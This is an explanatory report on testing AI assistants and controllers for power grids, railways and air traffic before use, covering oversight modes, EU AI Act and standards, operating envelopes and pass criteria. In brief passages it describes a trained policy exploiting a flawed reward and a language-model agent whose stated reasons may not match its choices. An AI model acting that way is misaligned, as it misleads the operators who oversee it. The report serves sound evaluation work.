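# Testing the robustness, resilience and interpretability of AI systems for power grids and transport networks before operators use them

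## What these AI systems do and what has to be tested

Power grids, railways and airspace are run from control rooms by operators who adjust the network minute by minute. The organisations responsible for these networks (network companies) have begun to give operators AI assistants, which recommend actions for the operator to accept or reject. Researchers are also building AI controllers, which choose actions and can carry them out themselves. A mistake by either kind of system can cause problems elsewhere in the network. One badly chosen switching action can overload a line a hundred kilometres away, and one train held at the wrong junction can delay dozens behind it. The days when such mistakes matter most are rare, so a few quiet months of use prove little, and most of the testing has to happen beforehand, in simulation and in trials.

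### Three control rooms

Electricity flows from power stations to consumers along every available path, dividing between them according to physical laws. Each line has a thermal limit. If too much current heats a line, protective equipment disconnects it, and the power it carried moves onto neighbouring lines. Grid operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 60 megawatts and have a limit of 100. If one fails, the other must carry 120 megawatts, which exceeds its limit, so the operator has to act while both lines are still working within their limits.

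One remedy is a topology action, which switches how lines and equipment connect so that power spreads over other routes. These actions cost little, but a large grid allows an enormous number of them. Another remedy is redispatch, in which the company instructs one power station to produce less and another, in a better place, to produce more, and usually pays for the change. Operators can also limit consumption or draw on batteries. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes staff of European grid, rail and air traffic companies, describes engineers who search for the right remedy by experience and check candidates by hand in a simulation, under time pressure. Each remedy has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to take effect. If a line will trip at 14:40,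 a power station that needs fifteen minutes to change its output must get the instruction by 14:25, while a two-minute switching action can wait until 14:38. An AI assistant for this job would propose a remedy before its last time to decide.

Breakdowns, defects and late trains keep disrupting the dense timetables that railway dispatchers work from. When a train fails between two stations, the dispatcher can slow the trains behind it, reroute them or change their platforms. Each choice uses track that another train needed, so a sensible local fix can cause problems an hour later and two junctions away. According to Mussi and colleagues, dispatchers have minutes to act in an emergency and up to a few hours for ordinary adjustments. They have more protection against their own mistakes than air traffic controllers do, because signalling equipment normally blocks conflicting routes whatever the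 dispatcher asks for. Bad rescheduling therefore usually causes delay and gridlock.

Each air traffic controller looks after a block of airspace called a sector and keeps the aircraft in it apart, typically by at least five nautical miles horizontally when radar covers the route. If two flight paths will bring aircraft too close, the controller resolves the conflict by changing a heading, height or speed. At EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe, the tools only detect conflicts and the controller must solve them, according to EUROCONTROL's undated *ARGOS Factsheet*. Supervisors split and merge sectors as traffic and staffing change, and flow managers decide hours ahead how many flights a region can take.

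### How a trained controller works

Much of the research on AI for these decisions uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in a simulator. At each step the program receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the network, and picks an action. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the network is doing. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one simulated run. A week of grid operation in five-minute steps makes an episode of 2,016 steps, which ends early if the grid collapses.

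| Network | Observation | Action | Example of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Line flows, generation, consumption, switch positions | Topology action, redispatch, or nothing | Spare capacity on the lines, minus the cost of redispatch |
| Railway | Train positions, delays, blocked track | Change of speed, path or platform | Minus the total delay |
| Air traffic | Positions, heights, speeds, flight plans | Change of heading, height or speed | Minus extra distance flown, with a large penalty for lost separation |

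Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode,

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a blackout 100 steps ahead, a little over eight hours on a five-minute grid, enters the sum at about 37 per cent of its weight. An evaluator should ask for this number, since a heavily discounted policy can look good for hours while it uses up the options that the evening peak will require.

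The reward deserves the same suspicion, because it only approximates what the company wants, and training optimizes the reward even where the two differ. If the reward leaves out wear on switches, for example, the policy may operate them too often. The policy has also been trained only on conditions the simulator produced. Engineers call a difference between training conditions and conditions in use a distribution shift. Some shift is certain on a real network, because companies build new lines and customers change their habits.

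Many network companies already use optimisers, which fail in different ways from trained policies. An optimiser contains an explicit model of the network, a list of limits and an objective to minimise, and it solves the problem afresh each time. Any solution it returns respects the limits as far as the model is right, and an engineer can usually find out which limit forced the choice. But an optimiser may not finish before the line trips, because fifty switches that can each be open or closed give about 10¹⁵ combinations. A trained policy answers in a fraction of a second because the slow computation happens during training, but nothing in an ordinary neural network guarantees that the answer respects any of the limits.

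A language-model agent is built around a general model trained largely on text. The model receives the situation and the goal in words and calls other programs, such as a power-flow calculator, for the numerical work. The agent can handle requests that nobody trained it for, but it can also give different answers to the same question put in different words, and the reasons it writes out may not be what produced its choice. Testers need to run each scenario many times with varied wording, and to test the agent together with the programs it can call.

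### Who carries out the decision

The same trained policy can sit behind a recommendation screen or act directly on the network, and the two uses need different tests.

When an AI system recommends actions, the operator takes part in every decision. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes the sequence for a congested grid. A human dispatcher monitors the grid at five-minute intervals and identifies a need to intervene. The AI assistant proposes a remedy, with its predicted effect and a level of confidence. The dispatcher then accepts it, asks for more information, or looks for another remedy, if necessary by manual simulation. The test covers the dispatcher and the assistant together. Mussi and colleagues describe an operator who trusts the assistant too much during an emergency and neglects the manual steps that would have relieved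 a congested line.

In supervised action, the AI controller carries out the decision, but a person either consents first or watches and can stop it. Consent is a useful safeguard only if the person has time to judge the proposal. An operator who receives a proposal thirty seconds before the deadline can approve it but has little time to assess it, and a test that allows unlimited thinking time will miss this problem. Mussi and colleagues concede that how far human oversight is feasible in practice remains an open question.

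Under autonomous action, nobody approves individual decisions. In the railway version that Mussi and colleagues describe, the system monitors trains and tracks, detects problems, decides what to do and does it, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as delay thresholds or the priority of different trains. People then oversee the system over hours or days. Between their reviews, either the controller itself must avoid unsafe actions or a run-time guard, which is a separate check, must block them before they take effect.

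A single product can combine these degrees of automation. The 2023 *ARGOS* slides from the Maastricht centre (MUAC) propose full automation of aircraft separation in basic traffic and decision support for controllers in complex traffic. Testers of such a design also have to check whether the system recognises in time that basic traffic has become complex, and whether a controller who has been idle can take over.

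### Robustness, resilience and interpretability

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when something disturbs its inputs or operating conditions. Resilience is how fully and how quickly it recovers after a disturbance has degraded its performance. Tjhay and colleagues make a similar distinction, and point out that the EU's AI Act requires robustness but does not specify how to measure it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why the system gave a particular output, and an explanation is the information given to help them understand it.

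A hypothetical test shows how a controller can do well on one of the three properties and poorly on another. Controllers A and B each run the same grid for 100 simulated weeks. Each week, a meter on a busy line fails and reads zero for half an hour. Controller A maintains normal performance in 98 of the weeks. In the other two, it responds to the false zero by switching a substation into a layout that was not in its training, and performance stays degraded for the remaining 1,008 steps of the week. Controller B's performance drops in 20 of the weeks but returns to normal within three steps each time.

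Controller A is more robust than B if robustness is measured by the share of weeks that pass undisturbed, which is 98% for A and 80% for B. But A never recovers from a disturbance, while B always does. Over the whole test, A spends 2,016 steps in a degraded state and B spends 60. An evaluator who reported only the share of undisturbed weeks would choose A, even though it can leave a grid in a degraded state for three and a half days.

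Suppose B is a large neural network whose only output is an instruction to split the busbars at a certain substation. Busbars are the conductors where lines meet, and splitting them separates the lines into groups. B has excellent performance scores but is almost impossible to interpret, so the operator cannot tell whether it is responding to a real overload or to the broken meter. With two minutes left, the operator can only obey or ignore the instruction, and cannot usefully supervise B. Adding a written explanation helps only if it accurately describes how B makes decisions, which the performance scores cannot establish.

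### What is in use in late 2026

The systems with a public record of live use mostly work hours or days ahead of events, or on paperwork. The largest is the American system Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). SMART, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bought from Air Space Intelligence, predicts congestion and coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart, according to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announcement. Limited use began around Washington on 21 September 2026; *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART does not control aircraft and that staff must review its recommendations. On 10 November the FAA said it was extending the system to all 22 of its en route centres. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that specialists forward the recommendations to a national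 command centre, managers at each facility decide whether to follow them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures measure benefit and don't show how the system behaves when a data feed fails or a storm moves off its forecast track. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation and training, and requested details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The nationwide extension came 50 days after the launch, and Ryan notes that the announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training.

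AI systems that help resolve conflicts between aircraft are still at the trial stage. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, had eight experienced controllers work simulated traffic for three days, with conflict detection alone and with two kinds of added advice, one from an AI system trained on real controllers' decisions and the other from expert judgment. SESAR said it was too early to give outcomes, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace.

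In Britain, Project Bluebird is developing AI controllers for the same task. Its partners are the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (De Ath, Everson and colleagues, 2026) presents the project's simulation of the airspace that London's control centre handles, built for training and evaluating such systems. The project's AI controllers also took the radar skills exams that NATS trainees must take and failed at the first attempt, according to a 2025 article from CANSO, the trade body for air navigation companies. This result is more informative than most because the standard existed before the AI and also applies to human candidates. Aerospace America describes preparatory trials on historical flight records, leading to live trials planned for 2026. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring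 the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still listed among the project's aims a live shadow trial, in which a system runs on live data but its outputs have no effect on the network.

Grid companies use AI mostly outside the control room. PJM, which runs the transmission grid across a large part of the eastern United States, has an AI tool that reviews applications to connect new power stations. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, lists forecasting, outage planning and operator training as further possibilities and rules out autonomous operation of the grid as a goal. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, reports that utilities in New York use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service, and that the state is about to start monitoring that use. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as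 a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, found that outputs that are uneven or can't be audited hold back wider use, and quotes an expert who doubts that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system did and why.

Railways have the least public evidence of AI in use. Mussi and colleagues describe AI rescheduling as something network companies are exploring, and published accounts of its use in live dispatching are hard to find. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* covers the progress of the EU project AI4REALNET to September 2025. That project's work, like much of the work on all three networks, is still done in simulators. Evaluators in 2026 therefore have almost no history of operational failures to learn from and have to produce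 their own evidence.

### The order of the work

The network company first defines the operating envelope, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and the results it must reach there. It does this before anyone sees a score, because criteria written afterwards tend to fit whatever the system achieved. Evaluators then choose or build a simulation that covers the envelope and compare it with records from the real network. Next, they stress-test the system with changed conditions, rare faults, corrupted measurements and deliberate attacks. They then establish what an operator needs to know in the time available and check that the system's explanations match what it does. Trials with operators come after this work, because further changes to the system would make their results obsolete. The company releases the system last and in stages, starting with shadow operation,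 in which it runs without influencing the network. The company often has to return to earlier steps. If a controller fails on winter evenings, the company may retrain it, which puts every earlier pass in doubt. Or it may exclude winter evenings from the envelope, and then someone has to decide who runs the grid on those evenings and how the handover works.

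## What laws and standards require, and what they leave open

A network company writing its pass criteria must also satisfy the laws and standards that cover the system. The main law in the European Union is the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Rail and aviation have their own safety laws, and international standards cover neural networks and safety equipment in general. In the United States, grid companies must follow reliability standards whatever tools they use, but the documents on AI itself are advisory. Nearly all of these documents specify kinds of evidence and leave the company to decide what result counts as a pass.

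### Grid and road systems under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the laws in Annex I and must pass an assessment by an independent body. Annex III includes safety components used to manage and operate road traffic and the electricity supply, but it does not list railways or air traffic control.

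Most cases therefore depend on what "safety component" means. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and redefined the term. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. A system that serves only non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation or user assistance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider, the company that supplies the system, determines its intended purpose. An evaluator should get that purpose in writing and also check what happens when the system fails, because a product described as an efficiency tool can still qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety.

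The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published two months before the amendment, interpret the older definition. Under these guidelines, classification depends on whether the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous situations, limiting damage or supervising another safety system, and on whether a backup could prevent the harm. They cover only companies that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive on the resilience of critical entities. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same AI system falls outside the rules if a company without that designation uses it. Companies need not tell suppliers whether they have been designated, so a supplier may not know whether its product is high-risk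 for a particular customer. The Commission suggests that buyers write the high-risk requirements into their contracts.

The draft's examples show how small the difference between a high-risk system and an excluded one can be. A system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, but an analytics platform that only informs traffic managers is not. For the grid, the Commission counts as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in operating data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown. It excludes a system that detects anomalies for an operator to check, and another that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads in time. One product could fit all three grid descriptions. The Commission excludes the warning system partly because, it says, a false alarm causes no outage. That reason does not cover missed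 alarms, which matter more once operators rely on the warnings.

Another example in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) is hard to reconcile with the amended Act. The draft describes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes, and says that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the supply, but it excludes the system because the link to harm is not direct. The amended Act does not require a direct link and treats a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The guidelines state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

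On this reading, an AI controller that switches lines to relieve overloads is very probably high-risk when a designated company uses it, because it acts directly on the equipment and its failure can black out a region. An AI assistant that only recommends the same switching actions may or may not be high-risk. Tjhay and colleagues call congestion management a high-risk task even when a human dispatcher makes the choice, but several of the Commission's exclusions depend on a human operator being present. A cautious company would test the assistant as if it were high-risk. The company needs most of the same evidence to decide whether to release the assistant, and producing it after a ruling that the assistant is high-risk would cost more.

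### Railways and air traffic control

The AI Act's technical requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of its Annex I. The rail interoperability directive is in Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and Article 15 on robustness is not one of them. The Act instead amends the Section B laws, so the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts detailed rail rules about AI safety components.

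The same duty applies to detailed rules under the EU's civil aviation regulation, and the July amendment extended it to more parts of that regulation. Annex I's aviation entry covers only unmanned aircraft and their equipment, so the Act's requirements will apply to a tool for air traffic controllers mainly through aviation rules. The phrase "taking into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom. According to the European Parliament and Council, it must respect the technical character of aviation and not interfere with existing certification and enforcement. They expect sector rules to include matching requirements "in due course". Until then, evaluators work from existing rail and aviation law.

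Some railway systems may fall entirely outside the AI Act. The supplier of a rescheduling assistant can argue that the assistant is not a safety component because signalling equipment guards against collisions. The Commission's draft weakens that argument a little, because it lists gridlock that delays ambulances among the dangers of an AI road traffic controller.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second edition of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper grades systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems have advanced automation. The guidance covers Levels 1 and 2, so it probably would not apply to the fully automated separation that the Maastricht centre has proposed for basic traffic.

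EASA asks the applicant to define the operating envelope, document the data and training, and verify that the trained model stays stable and robust in adverse conditions. Other objectives cover explanations and the work of the people who use the system. The applicant proposes the metrics, and EASA sets no single pass mark for all systems. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into detailed specifications and accepted means of compliance. Provisions for particular fields of aviation are to follow. EASA wrote the first edition of the concept paper in 2021 for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A controller that learned by trial and error has no fixed training set to document, so the evidence about data quality has to come from the simulator. An evaluator of such a controller should therefore check which objectives still apply.

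### Article 15 and the postponed dates

Article 15 sets the main technical requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that testing has confirmed.

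Article 15 also requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside it, in its surroundings, or from people and other systems. In a grid control room, these would include a dead meter, a forecast feed that stops and an operator entering the wrong switch position. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but sets no recovery time. A controller that withstands most faults but never recovers from the rest, like Controller A in the earlier example, could therefore look acceptable unless the evaluator measures recovery separately.

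If a system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires the provider to reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs. This could happen to a dispatching assistant that learns from a log of decisions, many of which it recommended. On cybersecurity, the article lists manipulated training data, tampered components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Under the July amendment, a system automatically satisfies Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. Even if a system meets the legal requirements this way, the company still needs to know how the controller behaves when someone falsifies a line measurement.

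These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. The European Parliament and Council moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through Annex I. A system already on the market or in service by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model if the first unit lawfully reached the market in time. A vendor that sells one copy of a grid controller in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15. Network companies retrain such controllers when the grid changes, and the amendment does not list retraining as an example of either a significant or a minor design change.

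The legislators postponed the dates partly because the harmonised standards were late. These are European standards whose references the EU publishes in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Following an international standard gives no such presumption unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised one. Without a harmonised standard, the provider has to justify its own methods. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing harmonised standards for the AI Act, including one on accuracy and robustness. The July amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with both the AI Act and the law for their sector.

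### Standards for neural networks and for safety equipment

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers the use of formal methods (mathematical proof) to assess the robustness of neural networks. It describes several properties that an evaluator can try to prove.

Stability means that the output stays the same for every input within a stated range. If f is the network, x the observed state of the grid and ε the largest disturbance considered, the evaluator has to prove that

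f(x + δ) = f(x) for every disturbance δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the disturbance. This suits a controller that picks from a fixed list of topology actions. Sensitivity concerns how far the output moves, which suits numerical outputs such as the megawatts in a redispatch instruction. One way to write such a requirement is

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L for the same disturbances,

where L is the largest change the company will accept. Reachability concerns a sequence of decisions. The evaluator starts from a set of possible states, follows the controller's actions step by step and asks whether the network can enter a state such as a blackout.

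Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts, its meter reads 92, and the meter can be wrong by 2. A stable controller chooses the same switching action for every reading from 90 to 94. If L is 5, its redispatch instructions over that range differ by at most 5 megawatts from the instruction it gives at 92. A reachability proof might show that no line exceeds its limit during the next hour, or 12 five-minute steps. An evaluator needs more than one of these properties, because a controller that never acts is stable but may let the line overload.

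Tjhay and colleagues object that the standard mainly fits tasks such as classification and provides no performance metrics for its properties. Their own metrics for grid controllers measure stability by how often a disturbance changes the controller's decision, and reachability by the number of steps before the grid fails. These counts come from simulated runs and are weaker than proofs. If no decision changes in 10,000 disturbed steps, the evaluator knows only about those 10,000 disturbances, whereas a proof would cover every disturbance up to size ε.

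Standards for safety equipment start from hazards. Users of IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, identify what can go wrong, decide how far a safety function must reduce the risk, and show that the hardware and software achieve that reduction. The standard is one of the few discussed here that include numbers, giving a range of tolerable failure rates for each safety integrity level. European railway standards use the same kind of levels.

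Neural networks fit this scheme badly. Engineers usually support a claim about software with measures such as code coverage, the share of the program that their tests have run. A single calculation by a neural network runs nearly all of its code, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, which code coverage does not measure. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, recognises this problem. According to Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, it divides the work into acquiring data, learning from it and generating outputs. It recommends safeguards in the system's architecture, robust learning techniques and monitoring during operation. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when they wrote.

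Lefebvre Renard and colleagues work for the train manufacturer Alstom, which has to get its products approved under these rules. They conclude that the AI Act and the standards still give no clear route to compliance for safety-critical railway uses, and that this is one reason railways limit AI to tasks that are not safety-critical. For now, a railway company that wants to use a neural network can keep the safety function in conventional equipment and test the network on the basis that this equipment must contain its mistakes.

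### Rules and guidance in the United States

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards that American grid companies must follow. One of them requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment of the grid takes place at least every 30 minutes. An operator that uses an AI system for part of this work must still meet the deadline when the system fails, so its tests should include a failure just before an assessment is due. NERC has also published a white paper on the uses and risks of AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but NERC white papers are not binding.

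The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and is preparing a version, called a profile, for critical infrastructure. The sectors it will cover include energy, water and transportation, according to the standards institute ANSI in *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Sheh and Stanley describe the plan in their two-page *Concept Note* (7 April 2026). They want the profile to support rigorous testing and address the need for deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Their examples include optimisation systems that lose performance gradually in bad conditions and alert human supervisors. They promise "measurable steps" but give no metrics or thresholds.

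These headings can guide a test plan even without numbers. Deterministic behaviour means that the same input always produces the same output. An evaluator can check this by replaying recorded grid states and comparing the decisions. A language-model agent is more likely to fail this test than a fixed neural network that always selects its highest-scoring action.

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to test AI systems away from live equipment first, keep people responsible for decisions and plan for a safe state if the AI fails. They also warn against letting large language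 models make safety decisions. The advice is not binding, but it gives evaluators a reason to ask how the power grid or transport network behaves in the minutes after someone switches off the AI system.

| Document | Scope | Legal force | Evidence it asks for | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI, including grid and road safety components | Binding from December 2027 (Annex III) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity suited to the use | None |
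| EU rail and aviation laws | Products and services in each sector | Binding; AI requirements to follow in detailed rules | Existing safety evidence, later adapted for AI | In sector rules, none specific to AI |
| EASA concept paper | Level 1 and 2 machine learning in aviation | Guidance; consultation on formal provisions began in November 2025 | Operating envelope, data, training, stability, human factors | None for all systems |
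| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Neural networks | Voluntary | Proofs of properties such as stability, sensitivity and reachability | None; the evaluator sets the range |
| IEC 61508 | Electrical and programmable safety systems | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Hazard analysis, proof of risk reduction | Yes, tolerable failure rates |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety-related systems | Guidance | Safeguards, monitoring, evidence on data and learning | None |
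| NERC reliability standards | North American grid | Binding in the United States | Compliance records for grid operation | Yes, for operating tasks; none for AI |
| NERC white paper | AI in real-time grid operation | Advice | Attention to uses and risks | None |
| Concept note by Sheh and Stanley | Critical infrastructure | Plan for a voluntary profile | Testing, fail-safe operation, explainability | None |
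| CISA and partners' principles | AI in operational technology | Advice | Offline tests, human oversight, a safe fallback | None |

### Who should set the numbers

Tjhay and colleagues object that the AI Act does not specify how to measure robustness, and this is true of Article 15. The article contains no metric, test or threshold, and only requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, presents its findings as a contribution to standards and methods that have yet to be developed.

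Although no authority has set an official threshold, Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. A provider that runs the tests first and then picks a threshold just below its score would break this rule. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the date of the written criteria with the date of the first test run.

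There is a good case for letting each sector set its own numerical requirements. Suppose the law required every AI system to make the right decision 99.9 per cent of the time. A grid controller making 288 decisions a day, one every five minutes, could make a mistake about every three and a half days. An airspace planning tool making four decisions a day could make one about every 250 days. The consequences of a mistake also differ between sectors. Signalling equipment can stop a dangerous train movement, while a wrong switching action on a grid may take effect at once. Grid companies and air traffic authorities already use limits, such as the N-1 rule and minimum distances between aircraft, to define what their networks can tolerate.

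The weakness of this approach is that the sectors have hardly begun to set such values for AI. Until they do, the provider chooses both the disturbance and the pass mark. A controller might keep 99 per cent of its decisions unchanged when measurements are off by 1 per cent, but only 70 per cent when they are off by 10 per cent. Its provider could report only the first figure and claim an excellent result. The size of the disturbance therefore needs a justification from outside the test. Tjhay and colleagues, for example, cap their simulated attacks at 10 per cent because earlier research found that the grid's own error checks miss changes up to that size. Regulators could require everyone to test the same disturbances and report all the results, while letting each sector set the pass mark.

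## Setting the operating limits and the pass criteria

No authority specifies numerical limits or pass criteria, so the network company has to set its own. It begins with the operating envelope, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, because a failure rate cannot be interpreted without them. It then decides which failures count against the system and how often each may happen.

### Writing the envelope

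The idea of an operating envelope comes from self-driving cars. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues for extending it to AI systems in general, because most audits cover a system's properties but not where people will use it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide an envelope into the range of each parameter and the relations between parameters. Landing speed, for example, has a range, but the acceptable speed also depends on the weather.

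The most detailed model for networks is *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), also known as DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a free 57-page document from DIN, the German standards institute. It follows the envelope through phases numbered 0 to 10, from the overall lifecycle to operation and monitoring. Risk analysis is phase 3 and the choice of attributes is phase 5, so the hazards help determine which variables matter. The specification sorts those variables into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Because it covers only fully automated rail vehicles, a grid company can borrow its structure but can't claim to comply with it. It also excludes assistance systems and general automated systems, and gives no envelopes for actual routes.

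A variable belongs in the operating envelope if it changes which action is right or how well the AI system can observe the network. The control room must also be able to measure it live to know when the network has left the envelope. For a grid, these variables include load, the share of wind and solar power, lines out of service and sensor coverage. For air traffic control, they include the number of aircraft in a sector, and for a railway, the number of trains per hour and the blocked tracks. The following hypothetical envelope for a grid assistant is arranged in DIN's three groups.

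| Group | Variable | Permitted range | Warning starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Network model | Matches the lines and substations in service | Any planned change within 24 hours |
| Environment | Air temperature | −15 to 38 °C | −12 or 35 °C |
| Dynamic | Total load | 1,500 to 4,800 MW | 1,700 or 4,600 MW |
| Dynamic | Wind and solar share of generation | 0 to 60% | 57% |
| Dynamic | Lines out of service | 0 to 2, but at most 1 if the wind and solar share exceeds 45% | One below the limit |
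| Dynamic | Valid measurements | At least 95% overall, and at most one missing per substation | 97% |

The last two rows contain relations as well as ranges. Without the per-substation limit, a grid with 2,000 measurements could lose 100 of them in one district and stay inside the envelope, even though the assistant would have almost no information about that district.

Experts usually set the ranges, but Christensen and colleagues point out that experts struggle with relations that depend on complex processes such as weather. They instead build the envelope from recorded data. They centre a smooth bump on each recorded state, and a new state counts as inside the envelope if the combined height of the bumps there exceeds a threshold. The company sets that threshold by deciding what share of valid states it will accept as wrongly excluded. If it accepts 1 per cent, a grid that produces a state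 every five minutes, or 288 a day, will have about three false exclusions daily. Recorded data also can't show that the AI system copes with the states inside the envelope, and they leave out new conditions, such as those created by a wind farm that opens next year.

Testers can also map the conditions in which a controller passes. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated robots by adding noise to the observations, the actions or both. One controller failed in about 3 per cent of runs when noise scaled to 10 per cent of the range affected only its actions, and in 68 per cent when it affected its observations too. The noisy observations probably caused most of those failures, because another controller, tested with a simulated car, failed in 84 per cent of runs with noisy observations alone and in 83 per cent with both kinds of noise. An operating envelope for such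 controllers therefore needs a strict minimum for measurement quality. If a company adopts the map as its envelope, it will test the controller only in conditions where the controller already passes. The company should first write the envelope it needs, then treat any gap between that envelope and the map as a finding.

### What happens at the edge

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests notifying the operator when the system nears the edge of its operating envelope, or extending the envelope by a safety margin beyond the conditions the company expects. The paper concedes that the edge can be hard to detect and that how to validate an envelope is an open research question.

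The company can size the margin from the time a handover takes. Suppose the wind and solar share can rise by one percentage point every five minutes and an operator needs 15 minutes to take over. The warning then has to come three points before the limit, which is why the table gives 57 per cent. The company should also set a stricter threshold for re-entering the envelope than for leaving it, for instance by withdrawing the warning only when the share falls below 54 per cent. This gap, which engineers call hysteresis, keeps the assistant from switching on and off when a value hovers around the limit.

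When an AI assistant leaves the envelope, it can mark its recommendations as unsupported or stop giving them. An AI controller needs a more careful rule, because stopping may be dangerous. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stressed grid survived only 152 of 764 simulated weeks under a policy of doing nothing. The envelope should therefore name the person or conventional program that takes over and the state in which the controller must leave the network.

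Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that methods exist for detecting when live data has drifted away from the training data, but if the company responds by retraining the model, it may also have to revise the envelope, which is slow and expensive.

### From hazards to failure criteria

A hazard analysis starts from what the company wants to avoid and works back to the system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes a widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts identify the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and then look for control actions that could lead to a hazard. On a grid the loss is a blackout, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) gives a congested line as one hazard that can lead to it.

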